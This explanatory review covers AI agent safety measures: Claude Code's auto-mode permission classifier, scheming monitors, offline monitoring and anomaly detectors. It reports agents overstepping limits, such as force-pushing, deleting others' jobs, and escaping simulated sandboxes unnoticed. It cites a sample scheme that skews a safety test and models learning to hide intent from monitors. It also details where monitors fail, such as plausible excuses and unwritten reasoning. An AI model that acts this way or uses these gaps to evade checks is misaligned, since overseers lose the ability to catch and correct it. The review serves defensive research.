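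Those participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until a prompt appeared. They often approved these prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

### The March 2026 results

Before releasing auto mode, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

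| | First stage alone | Full system |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positive rate, real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate, real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate, synthetic data theft | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut the number of harmless calls blocked from about 850 to about 40, but it also let through a larger number of dangerous actions. The first stage alone would have stopped more than half of the overreaching actions that the full system missed.

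The 17% miss rate corresponds to 9 of the 52 actions, so it is quite uncertain. One standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. For a measured rate p in n independent cases, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 9 misses in 52 it runs from about 9% to 30%. The true miss rate could easily be half or nearly twice the reported one.

The interval accounts only for chance. Anthropic found the 52 actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or it was later flagged. If nobody noticed a kind of overreach, it isn't in the sample, and the classifier may be worse at catching it.

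Precision depends on how often agents attempt dangerous actions, which Anthropic hasn't published. Suppose it is one tool call in a thousand. With recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%,

precision = (0.83 × 0.001) / (0.83 × 0.001 + 0.004 × 0.999) ≈ 17%

In 100,000 calls, the system would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. The first stage alone would have a precision of about 1%. The uncertainty about misses makes little difference, since precision would be between 15% and 19% for any miss rate from 9% to 30%. The base rate matters far more. Precision would be 68% if one call in a hundred were dangerous, and 2% if one in ten thousand were.

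The number of denials is hard to interpret because even a low rate of wrongful blocks adds up over a session. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful. But if a session contains 26 harmless calls and each has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one denial is about 10%. The denials at Gusto could therefore include many correct blocks or almost none.

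### Mistakes about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR", which the classifier treated as permission to force-push. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session.

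This probably explains why the second stage adds misses. A model that reasons about consent sometimes finds a bad reason to allow an action. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt but found no change that helped more than it hurt. The version that read only tool calls couldn't make this mistake because it didn't receive the user's messages, but for the same reason it couldn't detect when a user had asked for a force-push.

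In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests were deliberately unclear about their scope. In a typical prompt, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also had other people's jobs with similar names. The researchers defined in advance which items the user had authorized the agent to change.

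The agent made or attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something outside the authorized set. Auto mode missed 115 of these, or 81%, partly because 93 of the 253 changes were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing a stored file, it often edited the file that recorded what was in storage. Among the actions it checked, the classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32% of the authorized ones.

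These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the test placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, on simulated systems whose records happened to be in the project folder. Ji and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the rates with Anthropic's 17%. The test does show that the classifier was worse at stopping commands aimed at a single wrong item than commands that affected many items, although the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. The classifier usually doesn't know whose job a command would cancel, and without that information, cancelling one job looks routine.

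### Hard denies

Under Anthropic's hard denies, the classifier should refuse the worst actions even if the user explicitly asks for them. The built-in rule covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets somewhere they shouldn't go. Users who still want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Hard denies apply whether or not the user consented, so they should prevent some of the errors that the second stage introduced by misreading consent. In the March tests, the full system missed about 57 of the 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft, compared with 18 for the first stage alone. Anthropic hasn't published results from the same test with hard denies in place.

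Organizations can add their own hard denies, which, unlike their soft denies, a developer's personal exceptions can't override. But a hard deny still relies on a model to recognize the forbidden action. Claude Code applies deny rules in the settings file by matching text before the classifier runs, so they don't rely on a model, but they can miss the same operation written differently. An organization that badly wants to prevent something should probably use both kinds of rule.

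### Commands with hidden effects

Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge a command by what it would do rather than how it looks. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can read the script, because writing it was a tool call. But if the script was already in the project, the classifier may see only its name.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a test around this weakness. In each of 102 dangerous tasks, a user asks the agent to run a project tool that also secretly deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task has a harmless version in which the request and command are the same but the tool does only what it should. An approver that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two apart.

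With auto mode running, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced its classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and has a language model check what changed. If the model flags the changes, Caper undoes the command. The share of dangerous tasks ending in harm fell to 6.9%, and the share of matching harmless tasks blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the harm rate fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

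Wu and colleagues replaced Anthropic's classifier model with an OpenAI model and used another company's agent, so the absolute rates don't describe auto mode as Anthropic runs it. The comparison with Caper is more reliable because both used the same agent and judge model. In another experiment, a model tried to predict each command's effects from the files involved. It prevented slightly more harm than Caper but blocked 62% of the harmless twins. Seeing the actual effects helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

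Caper can't undo anything that leaves the closed copy, such as an email or a payment, so the researchers had to turn off its network access. That makes it poorly suited to agents that spend much of their time on the web.

### Auto mode and human approval

By August, Anthropic was ready to make auto mode the default in Claude Code, and it argued that most users would be safer than with manual approval. Its best evidence was the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands slipped in among their prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often they disagreed, which gives the full table:

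| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers refused just 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, so they were a poor backup for it.

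The testers had less to lose than real users. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is with actions that a user might have authorized. Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the study.

People did much better in Yan's experiment. The group that approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, and the model reviewer blocked about 54%. But Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each described in plain language, and had just spent time thinking about the kinds of action involved. Yan's model reviewer wasn't auto mode, either. Human approval seems to work tolerably well when prompts are few and easy to understand, but programmers don't encounter them that way. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of those prompts presumably concern harmless commands.

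Anthropic also compared manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000, but the safety systems flagged 160 of the manual sessions and 420 of the auto mode ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe.

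Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, tested the classifier over two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

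The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the unseen attacks are a better test. On those, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. If the miss rate on unseen attacks had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks, but Anthropic didn't report whether false alarms rose.

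Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether planted instructions could make an agent do something harmful. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. The test shows that the models and auto mode together resist these particular attacks, but it can't show how much auto mode adds.

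Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation. He was particularly worried about instructions that lead an agent to install a malicious package, because the command itself can look routine. Later that month, he wrote that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time.

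Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Changes since October

On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps for customers on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By mid-November, it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions still start in manual mode when a script runs Claude Code without a person present, or when an organization uses the settings for US health-privacy law.

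Anthropic has also been moving the check onto its own servers, where it runs as part of the request that generates the agent's next action. Claude Code blocks any action for which the server returns no verdict. When Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier, it now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, while the March tests used Sonnet 4.6. The different model, longer rule list and additional project information could make the current false positive and miss rates quite different from those in March.

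Anthropic collected its August evidence only in Claude Code, so it is less clear how well the results apply to the other apps that auto mode is being extended to. Programmers can undo many of an agent's mistakes with version control, and they usually name the branch or file they want changed. Someone who asks an assistant to "sort out my inbox" gives it much less detail about what they want, and may not be able to take back an email it sends.

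## Monitors given a broad definition of scheming

Claude Code's classifier decides whether a user agreed to an action. That helps with an overeager agent, but an agent could also do harm on purpose and make it look like part of the task, which AI safety researchers call scheming. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper et al., 2026) defines scheming as an AI model deceiving people about what it is doing and why, while it pursues a goal that conflicts with its task. Storf and colleagues tested whether this definition alone was enough to build a useful monitor.

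Behavior counts as scheming only if both parts of the definition apply. An agent that deletes the wrong files by mistake and reports the error isn't scheming, because it hasn't deceived anyone. The researchers also limited themselves to serious cases that reasonable people would agree about. The definition is a written principle rather than a rule list because it doesn't list specific forbidden actions, so the same command can be scheming in one trajectory and routine work in another.

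Each monitor is an ordinary language model with a prompt. After an agent finishes its task, the monitor reads the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, writes an explanation and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. It isn't given the agent's reasoning, because Storf and colleagues wanted a monitor that would still work if the reasoning were missing, unreadable or misleading. Researchers call this kind of monitor black-box because it uses only what an outsider could observe.

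### From one definition to 2,000 examples

Models rarely scheme spontaneously, so Storf and colleagues had language models write the examples, as Anthropic does for its Constitutional Classifiers. They built two systems, STRIDE and Gloom, and generated 1,000 trajectories with each, with the agent scheming in half of them. The researchers used the examples mainly to choose a prompt for the monitor, not to train a classifier.

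In STRIDE, one language model writes an entire trajectory, including the agent's commands and their supposed results. A second model rates its realism and explains what seems fake, and the first model revises it. Most trajectories pass within three or four rounds. At first, the second model flagged the scheming itself as unrealistic, so the first model removed it. The researchers had to instruct the second model to ignore the scheming when judging realism.

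Gloom gives one model a task and a secret goal, while another model simulates the computer by inventing the output of each command. Gloom can also produce harmless trajectories in which the agent is clumsy or makes accidental errors. These make a monitor less likely to treat every mistake as scheming.

In one STRIDE example, a user asks an agent to compare two AI models on a safety test. The agent finds 58 repeated questions, keeps the easier version of each, and tells the user that this improves data quality. The models then look safer than they are. But an honest, careless agent could have made the same change and given the same explanation. The example counts as scheming because of the agent's secret instructions, which the monitor never sees.

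A model that filtered the examples without seeing the agent's plan might discard schemes it failed to recognize, leaving only those that were easy to detect. Storf and colleagues therefore gave the model the plan, so it only had to check whether the agent had carried it out.

### Scoring only the low false positive rates

Agents based on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in five groups of software environments, where their commands really ran. They edited files, configured cloud servers, and handled simulated email and bank accounts. In half of the 7,500 test runs, the researchers also gave the agent a harmful side task, such as leaking account details or disabling logs used to oversee an AI system. They removed this instruction from the record before the monitor read it.

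Storf and colleagues scored the monitors by partial AUROC, a restricted measure of the kind that Richardson and colleagues suggested. It counts the area under the ROC curve only for false positive rates up to 20%, then divides by 0.2 so that a perfect monitor still scores 1:

partial AUROC = (1 / 0.2) × ∫ r(f) df, for f from 0 to 0.2

where r(f) is the monitor's recall at false positive rate f. The result is the monitor's average recall over that range. A monitor that guesses at random has a recall equal to its false positive rate, so its average is 0.1, not the 0.5 of ordinary AUROC.

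The researchers tried 15 prompts with each of three language models and kept the combination that did best on the synthetic examples. Its score on the test runs depended on where they had made the choice:

| Data used to choose the monitor | Partial AUROC on the test runs |
|---|---:|
| 1,000 Gloom trajectories | 0.853 |
| 1,000 STRIDE trajectories | 0.866 |
| 1,000 runs from the test environments | 0.81 |

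The first two monitors therefore caught about 85% of the schemes on average without any examples from the test environments, which is a strong result for a single definition. Prompts that did better on synthetic data generally did better on the test runs too.

Even so, a false positive rate of 20% is far too high for most deployments. OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. At 20%, ten million harmless trajectories would produce two million false alarms. False positive rates below 1% make up only a twentieth of the range that the partial AUROC covers. If a monitor's recall averaged about 89% over the rest of that range, it could score 0.85 while catching almost nothing at rates below 1%.

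The test is also too small to settle the matter, with only 3,750 harmless runs. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on them, its false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/3,750, or 0.08%, which would mean 8,000 false alarms in ten million trajectories.

The answer format had a large effect at low false positive rates. In a preliminary comparison on synthetic data, yes-or-no answers scored about 0.27 and ratings from 1 to 10 scored 0.905. A single yes-or-no answer, like gpt-oss-safeguard's labels, gives the operator no threshold to adjust. Averaging five yes-or-no answers raised the score to 0.495 but cost five times as much.

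### Why heavier tuning didn't help

Storf and colleagues next tried to improve the best prompts in two ways. In one, a person studied the monitor's errors and revised the prompt over three rounds, testing five versions each time. In the other, software rewrote the prompt automatically. Only revision by hand on STRIDE data gave a significant improvement over the best of the original 15 prompts, and some changes made the monitor worse on the test runs.

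The automatic method could only count each verdict as right or wrong, with the dividing line at a score of 5, so it didn't directly optimize the partial AUROC. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence of a monitor's limits than the similar failure of manual revision on Gloom data.

One explanation is that the synthetic examples contain quirks that real trajectories lack. A prompt tuned to these quirks will do better on the examples but no better elsewhere. The researchers inspected the later prompts and found signs of such tuning.

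A monitor tuned on runs from the test environments scored 0.81, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.83. It should have done better if the mismatch between synthetic and realistic data were the whole problem. The result makes the mismatch a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because this monitor had only one round of revision by hand and its tuning data covered only some of the five groups of environments.

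Prompting might limit how well monitors perform, because an instruction that corrects one kind of error can cause another. To test this, Storf and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on all 2,000 synthetic trajectories. They couldn't fine-tune the leading commercial models because the providers' content filters rejected the training data. Choosing a better prompt raised Kimi's score by 0.19, and fine-tuning gave no significant improvement beyond that. They tried only one fine-tuning setup, so another might still help.

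The remaining explanation is that an agent's actions don't always contain enough information. Monitors that could also read the agent's reasoning caught some schemes that its tool calls didn't reveal. No prompt could fully solve this. If a dishonest agent and an honest one leave the same record, as in the safety test example, a monitor that reads only the record has to give them the same score. Missing information seems the most convincing explanation for part of the gap, though nobody has measured how large a part. A stronger monitor might also notice more in the same record, but Storf and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro out of the main experiments because of the models' cost.

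### Assigned schemes and excluded failures

The researchers assigned each scheme and checked that it fitted their definition; the agents had no hidden goals of their own. An agent that developed a goal during training might choose subtler actions, wait for a better opportunity or spread its work over many tasks. The test therefore shows that the monitors can recognize new examples of behavior that people already consider scheming, but it is weaker evidence about schemes that nobody has imagined.

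A program checked whether each agent had completed its side task, for example by running a sabotaged function to see what it did. Storf and colleagues excluded the runs in which the agent hadn't succeeded, about 49% of those with a side task, because a program that checks only the final state can't label them. An agent that tried and failed can leave the same final state as one that ignored the instruction.

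But the reported recall applies only to schemes that worked. Failed attempts could be easier to notice, if the agent struggled visibly, or harder, if it stopped after one ambiguous step. They matter because an operator would much rather discover an agent's intentions from a failed attempt than a successful one.

### What the monitors noticed and missed

The monitors' written explanations suggest how they applied the definition. When they caught a scheme, their explanations often cited code that was more complicated than the task needed, or a difference between what the agent had told the user and what it had done. Some agents also revealed their schemes in code comments. These clues differ from those an anomaly detector would use, because complicated code is common and becomes suspicious only when nothing in the task explains it.

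The monitors mostly missed schemes that came with good excuses. Some agents openly described a suspicious action but made it sound harmless, and others gave a plausible technical reason for it. Schemes could also pass as excessive helpfulness, which is similar to the mistakes about consent that let actions through in auto mode. Auto mode's classifier is not given the agent's explanations, but Storf and colleagues' monitors need the agent's statements to the user to detect when it has misdescribed its work. Those statements can also contain excuses that lead a monitor to miss a scheme.

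### One general principle or several narrow ones

Storf and colleagues didn't compare their broad definition with a longer list of specific ones. The closest comparison is an older Anthropic experiment on training chatbots, reported in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used written principles to train preference models, which score an AI model's possible replies so that training can encourage the better ones.

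The specific principles covered five traits, including a stated desire for power and a stated desire for self-preservation, with four principles for each. The general constitution had a single criterion, which reply was best for humanity, worded nine ways. The cleanest comparison varied only the constitution. A language model judged the same pairs of replies under each one, and the researchers trained one preference model on each set of judgments.

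On questions about the five traits and closely related ones, the general constitution did slightly worse than the specific principles. It nearly matched them on some traits, but on questions about an AI's insistence on its own identity, it led to the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Kundu and colleagues suggested that this was because the trait's connection to the good of humanity is less obvious. The general constitution did better on ordinary harmful replies, which neither constitution described in detail.

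The general constitution worked on the five traits only with the largest preference model (175 billion parameters), not with the next largest (52 billion). A broad principle relies more on the model's ability to interpret it, which may be why Storf and colleagues' approach became practical only after language models had improved considerably.

The experiment tested stated preferences in short answers, so it doesn't show that a general principle would catch a harmful action in a long trajectory. Kundu and colleagues also warned that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an AI model whose judgment nobody can inspect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model will interpret a phrase such as "good for humanity" using its training data and may favor the views most common there. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers still hadn't studied how closely a model trained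 on a constitution follows each principle in it.

Storf and colleagues' approach was also less general than it appears. For STRIDE, they drew up 73 misaligned objectives, such as manipulating clinical trial data, and matched them with 77 settings. Gloom relied more on a language model to invent cases from the definition. The two scored almost the same, which suggests that the handwritten list wasn't essential, but the systems differed in too many other ways to isolate the list's effect.

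### Training an agent against its monitor

Training an agent not to scheme by penalizing it when a monitor flags it can teach it to scheme in ways the monitor misses. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for cheating on a task and 0.6 for doing it honestly, and loses 0.8 whenever the monitor flags it. If the monitor catches 90% of the cheating, the average reward for cheating is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, and training favors honesty. But if the agent finds a way to cheat that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, the average reward for cheating rises to 0.92, and training favors hidden cheating over honest work.

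Baker and colleagues observed this effect in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning, and the model learned to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave. Storf and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to rely on training alone, because a developer who sees fewer flags can't easily tell whether the agent has stopped scheming or become better at hiding it.

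The result also limits how a developer can use a good monitor. If a monitor has 85% recall on agents that haven't been trained against it, its recall may fall once they have. This can happen even if the monitor reads only actions, since training can also favor harmful actions that look more ordinary.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring models' reasoning alongside other safety methods, but they call the opportunity fragile and ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. Anthropic tried to account for this when it deployed a classifier in some of its training environments. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it first modified the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading the classifier. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that asking a model follow-up questions, and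 giving the monitor the reasoning behind its answers, made the model easier to monitor.

### Agents are becoming harder to monitor

Agents may also become harder to monitor just by becoming more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests leading models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor these models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

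凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had reached only about six minutes. A monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when instructed to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

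AISI's third experiment is closest to Storf and colleagues' test, because the monitor saw only the agent's actions. The researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

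The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so neither figure is an estimate of what the released model would do.

The increase may also not be entirely due to the monitor. The chance of an unnoticed escape is the chance that the agent escapes multiplied by the chance that the monitor misses an escape. If an older model escaped in 20% of its attempts and a newer one in 60%, and the monitor missed 75% of the escapes by each, the rate of unnoticed escapes would rise from 15% to 45% without any change in the monitor's recall. The danger to an operator triples whether the agent or the monitor is the cause, but if the agent is escaping more often, the remedy might be a stronger sandbox rather than a better monitor.

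Recent incidents outside the laboratory have been easier to detect. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for the AI evaluation organization METR, Rein (2026) observes that agents have so far left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in computer logs. Rein warns that this depends on agents being unable to tamper with the systems that record what they do.

### From a synthetic attack to a human reviewer

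Anthropic and OpenAI use monitors to review their own agents' trajectories after the work is done, a practice they call offline monitoring. They test the monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, argues that outsiders can't judge from the published results whether this monitoring works.

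Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks. But later filters may discard a flagged transcript before any person reads it, and GovAI found no figure for how many attacks reach human review. The chance that the company discovers an attack is a product of several steps:

P(discovery) = P(monitored) × P(flagged) × P(sent to a person) × P(person escalates)

Each factor after the first applies only to the attacks that passed the previous step. Suppose a company monitors 25% of some kind of activity, flags 90% of the attacks there, and sends 80% of the flagged attacks to a person, who recognizes 80% of them. The monitor's recall is 90%, but the company discovers only 14% of the attacks.

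A monitor's coverage can vary widely within one company. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarizes a report by Anthropic, says that one monitor read 25% of high-impact tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. If an agent misbehaved 100 times in that other traffic and Anthropic sampled each occasion independently, the sample would have only an 18% chance of including any of the misbehavior. Anthropic says it has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its leading models.

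The same post describes an incident in which the monitor's coverage mattered more than its criterion. An Anthropic employee's agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Offline monitoring covered none of the agents, and people found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but couldn't confirm this without a record.

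OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had independently reported. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in its first five months, many of them caused by OpenAI's own red-teaming, and none at the highest level, which covers coherent scheming. The monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, so it raised at most about one moderate alert per 10,000, few enough for human reviewers to handle. The lack of alerts at the highest level could mean that no agent schemed or that the monitor missed the scheming that occurred.

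GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures: the share of activity they monitor for each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also asks them to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise. Anthropic's August report partly follows the first recommendation. It also reports that about 50 trajectories a week reach manual review, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks the filters removed.

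The delay matters because offline monitoring can't stop an action that has already happened. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

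## Statistical detection in agent actions and user conversations

Storf and colleagues' monitors and Claude Code's classifier both require someone to describe misbehavior first. Statistical detectors may catch misbehavior that nobody described, but unusual activity is often harmless, as in network security.

### How Trajectory Guard judges a plan

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a small neural network that checks whether an agent's steps suit its task and form a sensible sequence. Advani trained it on 5,752 normal trajectories. Some were lists of instructions from fields such as banking and telecom, and others were sequences of tool calls.

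First, a language model turns the task and each step into its own embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. One part of the network compresses the task's embedding into 128 numbers, t. Another part processes the step embeddings in order and compresses the whole trajectory into 128 numbers, s.

Training then has two goals. One is to match plans to tasks. The network compares each task with its own trajectory, s, and with the trajectory of a different task, s′, and receives a penalty of

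max(0, d(t, s) − d(t, s′) + 1)

where d is the distance between two lists of numbers. The penalty disappears only when the wrong trajectory is at least one unit farther from the task than the right one. If the distances are 0.4 and 1.1, the penalty is 0.3, and training pushes the two further apart.

The other goal is to reconstruct the original steps from s alone. The network gets better at rebuilding the kinds of sequence it has seen, so an incoherent sequence should produce larger errors. The total penalty is the matching penalty plus half the reconstruction error.

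The trained network flags a trajectory whose fit is worse than a threshold. Advani chose the threshold using a validation set that included artificial anomalies, so the method needed some examples of what it was supposed to catch.

### What an F1 of 0.92 means

Advani tested the detector on 1,000 normal and 836 anomalous trajectories and reported precision, recall and their combined score, F1. The false positive rates below are calculated from the other columns and the numbers of normal and anomalous trajectories.

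| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | about 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | about 6% |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 | about 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | about 23% |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | about 17% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 | about 8% |
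| One-class SVM | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 | about 73% |
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 | about 78% |

The last three are standard anomaly detectors. Advani gave them the average of each trajectory's step embeddings, which hides a single bad step. In a ten-step trajectory, one odd step moves the average by only a tenth of its distance from the other steps.

The one-class SVM and the isolation forest learned nothing useful. Anomalies made up 836 of the 1,836 test trajectories, or 46%, so flagging trajectories at random would give a precision of about 0.46. The one-class SVM had a precision of 0.45 and the isolation forest 0.43. Flagging every trajectory would give an F1 of 0.63, higher than either detector's. Trajectory Guard's lead over these two is therefore weak evidence of its quality, and the autoencoder and the language-model judges are better comparisons.

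To find Trajectory Guard's false positive rate f, start from the anomalies it caught. A recall of 0.91 means about 761 of the 836. At a precision of 0.94, those 761 were 94% of all its flags, so there were about 49 false alarms:

f = 761 × (0.06 / 0.94) / 1,000 ≈ 4.9%

The rate varied with the type of trajectory. The same calculation gives about 4% for sequences of tool calls and nearly 10% for the business instructions.

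Suppose one run in a thousand is anomalous. In 100,000 runs, the detector would catch 91 of the 100 anomalies and raise about 4,900 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Its F1 would drop from 0.92 to about 0.04 only because anomalies were rarer. For half of its alarms to be real, its false positive rate would have to be about fifty times lower. Gemini 1.5 Flash would do no better, since its false positive rate is slightly higher. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) avoid F1 because misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark built to study it. They report recall at a false positive rate below 10%, but a limit of 10% is still far too high for an anomaly that occurs once in a thousand runs.

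Trajectory Guard's clearest advantage is speed, at 32 milliseconds per trajectory on a graphics processor, compared with 557 to 892 for the judges. Three of the judges ran on remote servers, so some of their time may have been network delay. A detector this fast could work as a first stage, like the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++, though a second stage couldn't catch the 9% of anomalies that Trajectory Guard misses.

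### Inserted steps and real misbehavior

Advani made the 836 anomalies by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal trajectories. In one example, an agent at a phone company has to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and transfer a business line. In the anomalous version, the agent also searches for new apps and checks for scheduled maintenance on a cell tower. In another example, an agent looking up new music closes the music app and opens a podcast app. Some inserted steps were dangerous, such as deleting a file at a risky location, but many would only waste time.

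The detector might also have learned clues that real misbehavior wouldn't provide. Inserting steps makes a trajectory longer, and Trajectory Guard reconstructs long sequences less accurately even when they are normal. Real agents often take hundreds of steps, but its F1 fell from 0.96 for trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of eleven or more, with more false alarms among the long ones.

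Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections. It flagged 86% of 3,802 trajectories from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures by groups of agents. Neither collection included normal trajectories, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The trajectories also came from systems unlike those in the training data, so the detector may have flagged some only because they were unfamiliar.

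A plan can fit its task and still be harmful. If a user asks an agent to send threatening messages and it does so efficiently, its steps match the request and follow a sensible order. An agent that hides a scheme inside plausible work could escape detection for the same reason. Trajectory Guard is better suited to catching agents that are confused or have been diverted from their task, as long as the diversion changes their steps.

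### Learning from errors or from normal tool use

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector directly on anomalies. They took successful trajectories, changed one step in each, and had a language model continue from there as though the error had happened. Because they chose the step, they knew where each error began. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the resulting balanced set of 63,484 trajectories.

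The altered trajectories fall into three groups. In some, the agent fails its task because of bad reasoning or a wrong action. In others, it succeeds but wastes steps, for instance by cleaning the same object twice. In the rest, it keeps going even though the task is impossible or already done. Only the last group closely resembles the overreach that Claude Code's auto mode is meant to prevent, and even there the agent might do no harm.

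TrajAD's F1 score, averaged over normal and anomalous trajectories, was 82%, compared with 70% for the same model before fine-tuning. It identified the exact step where the error began in 54% of cases, up from 6%. Locating the error could let an agent return to the last good step instead of starting again. A version of the detector trained without household robot tasks still did well at recognizing anomalies in them, but found the right step only 38% of the time.

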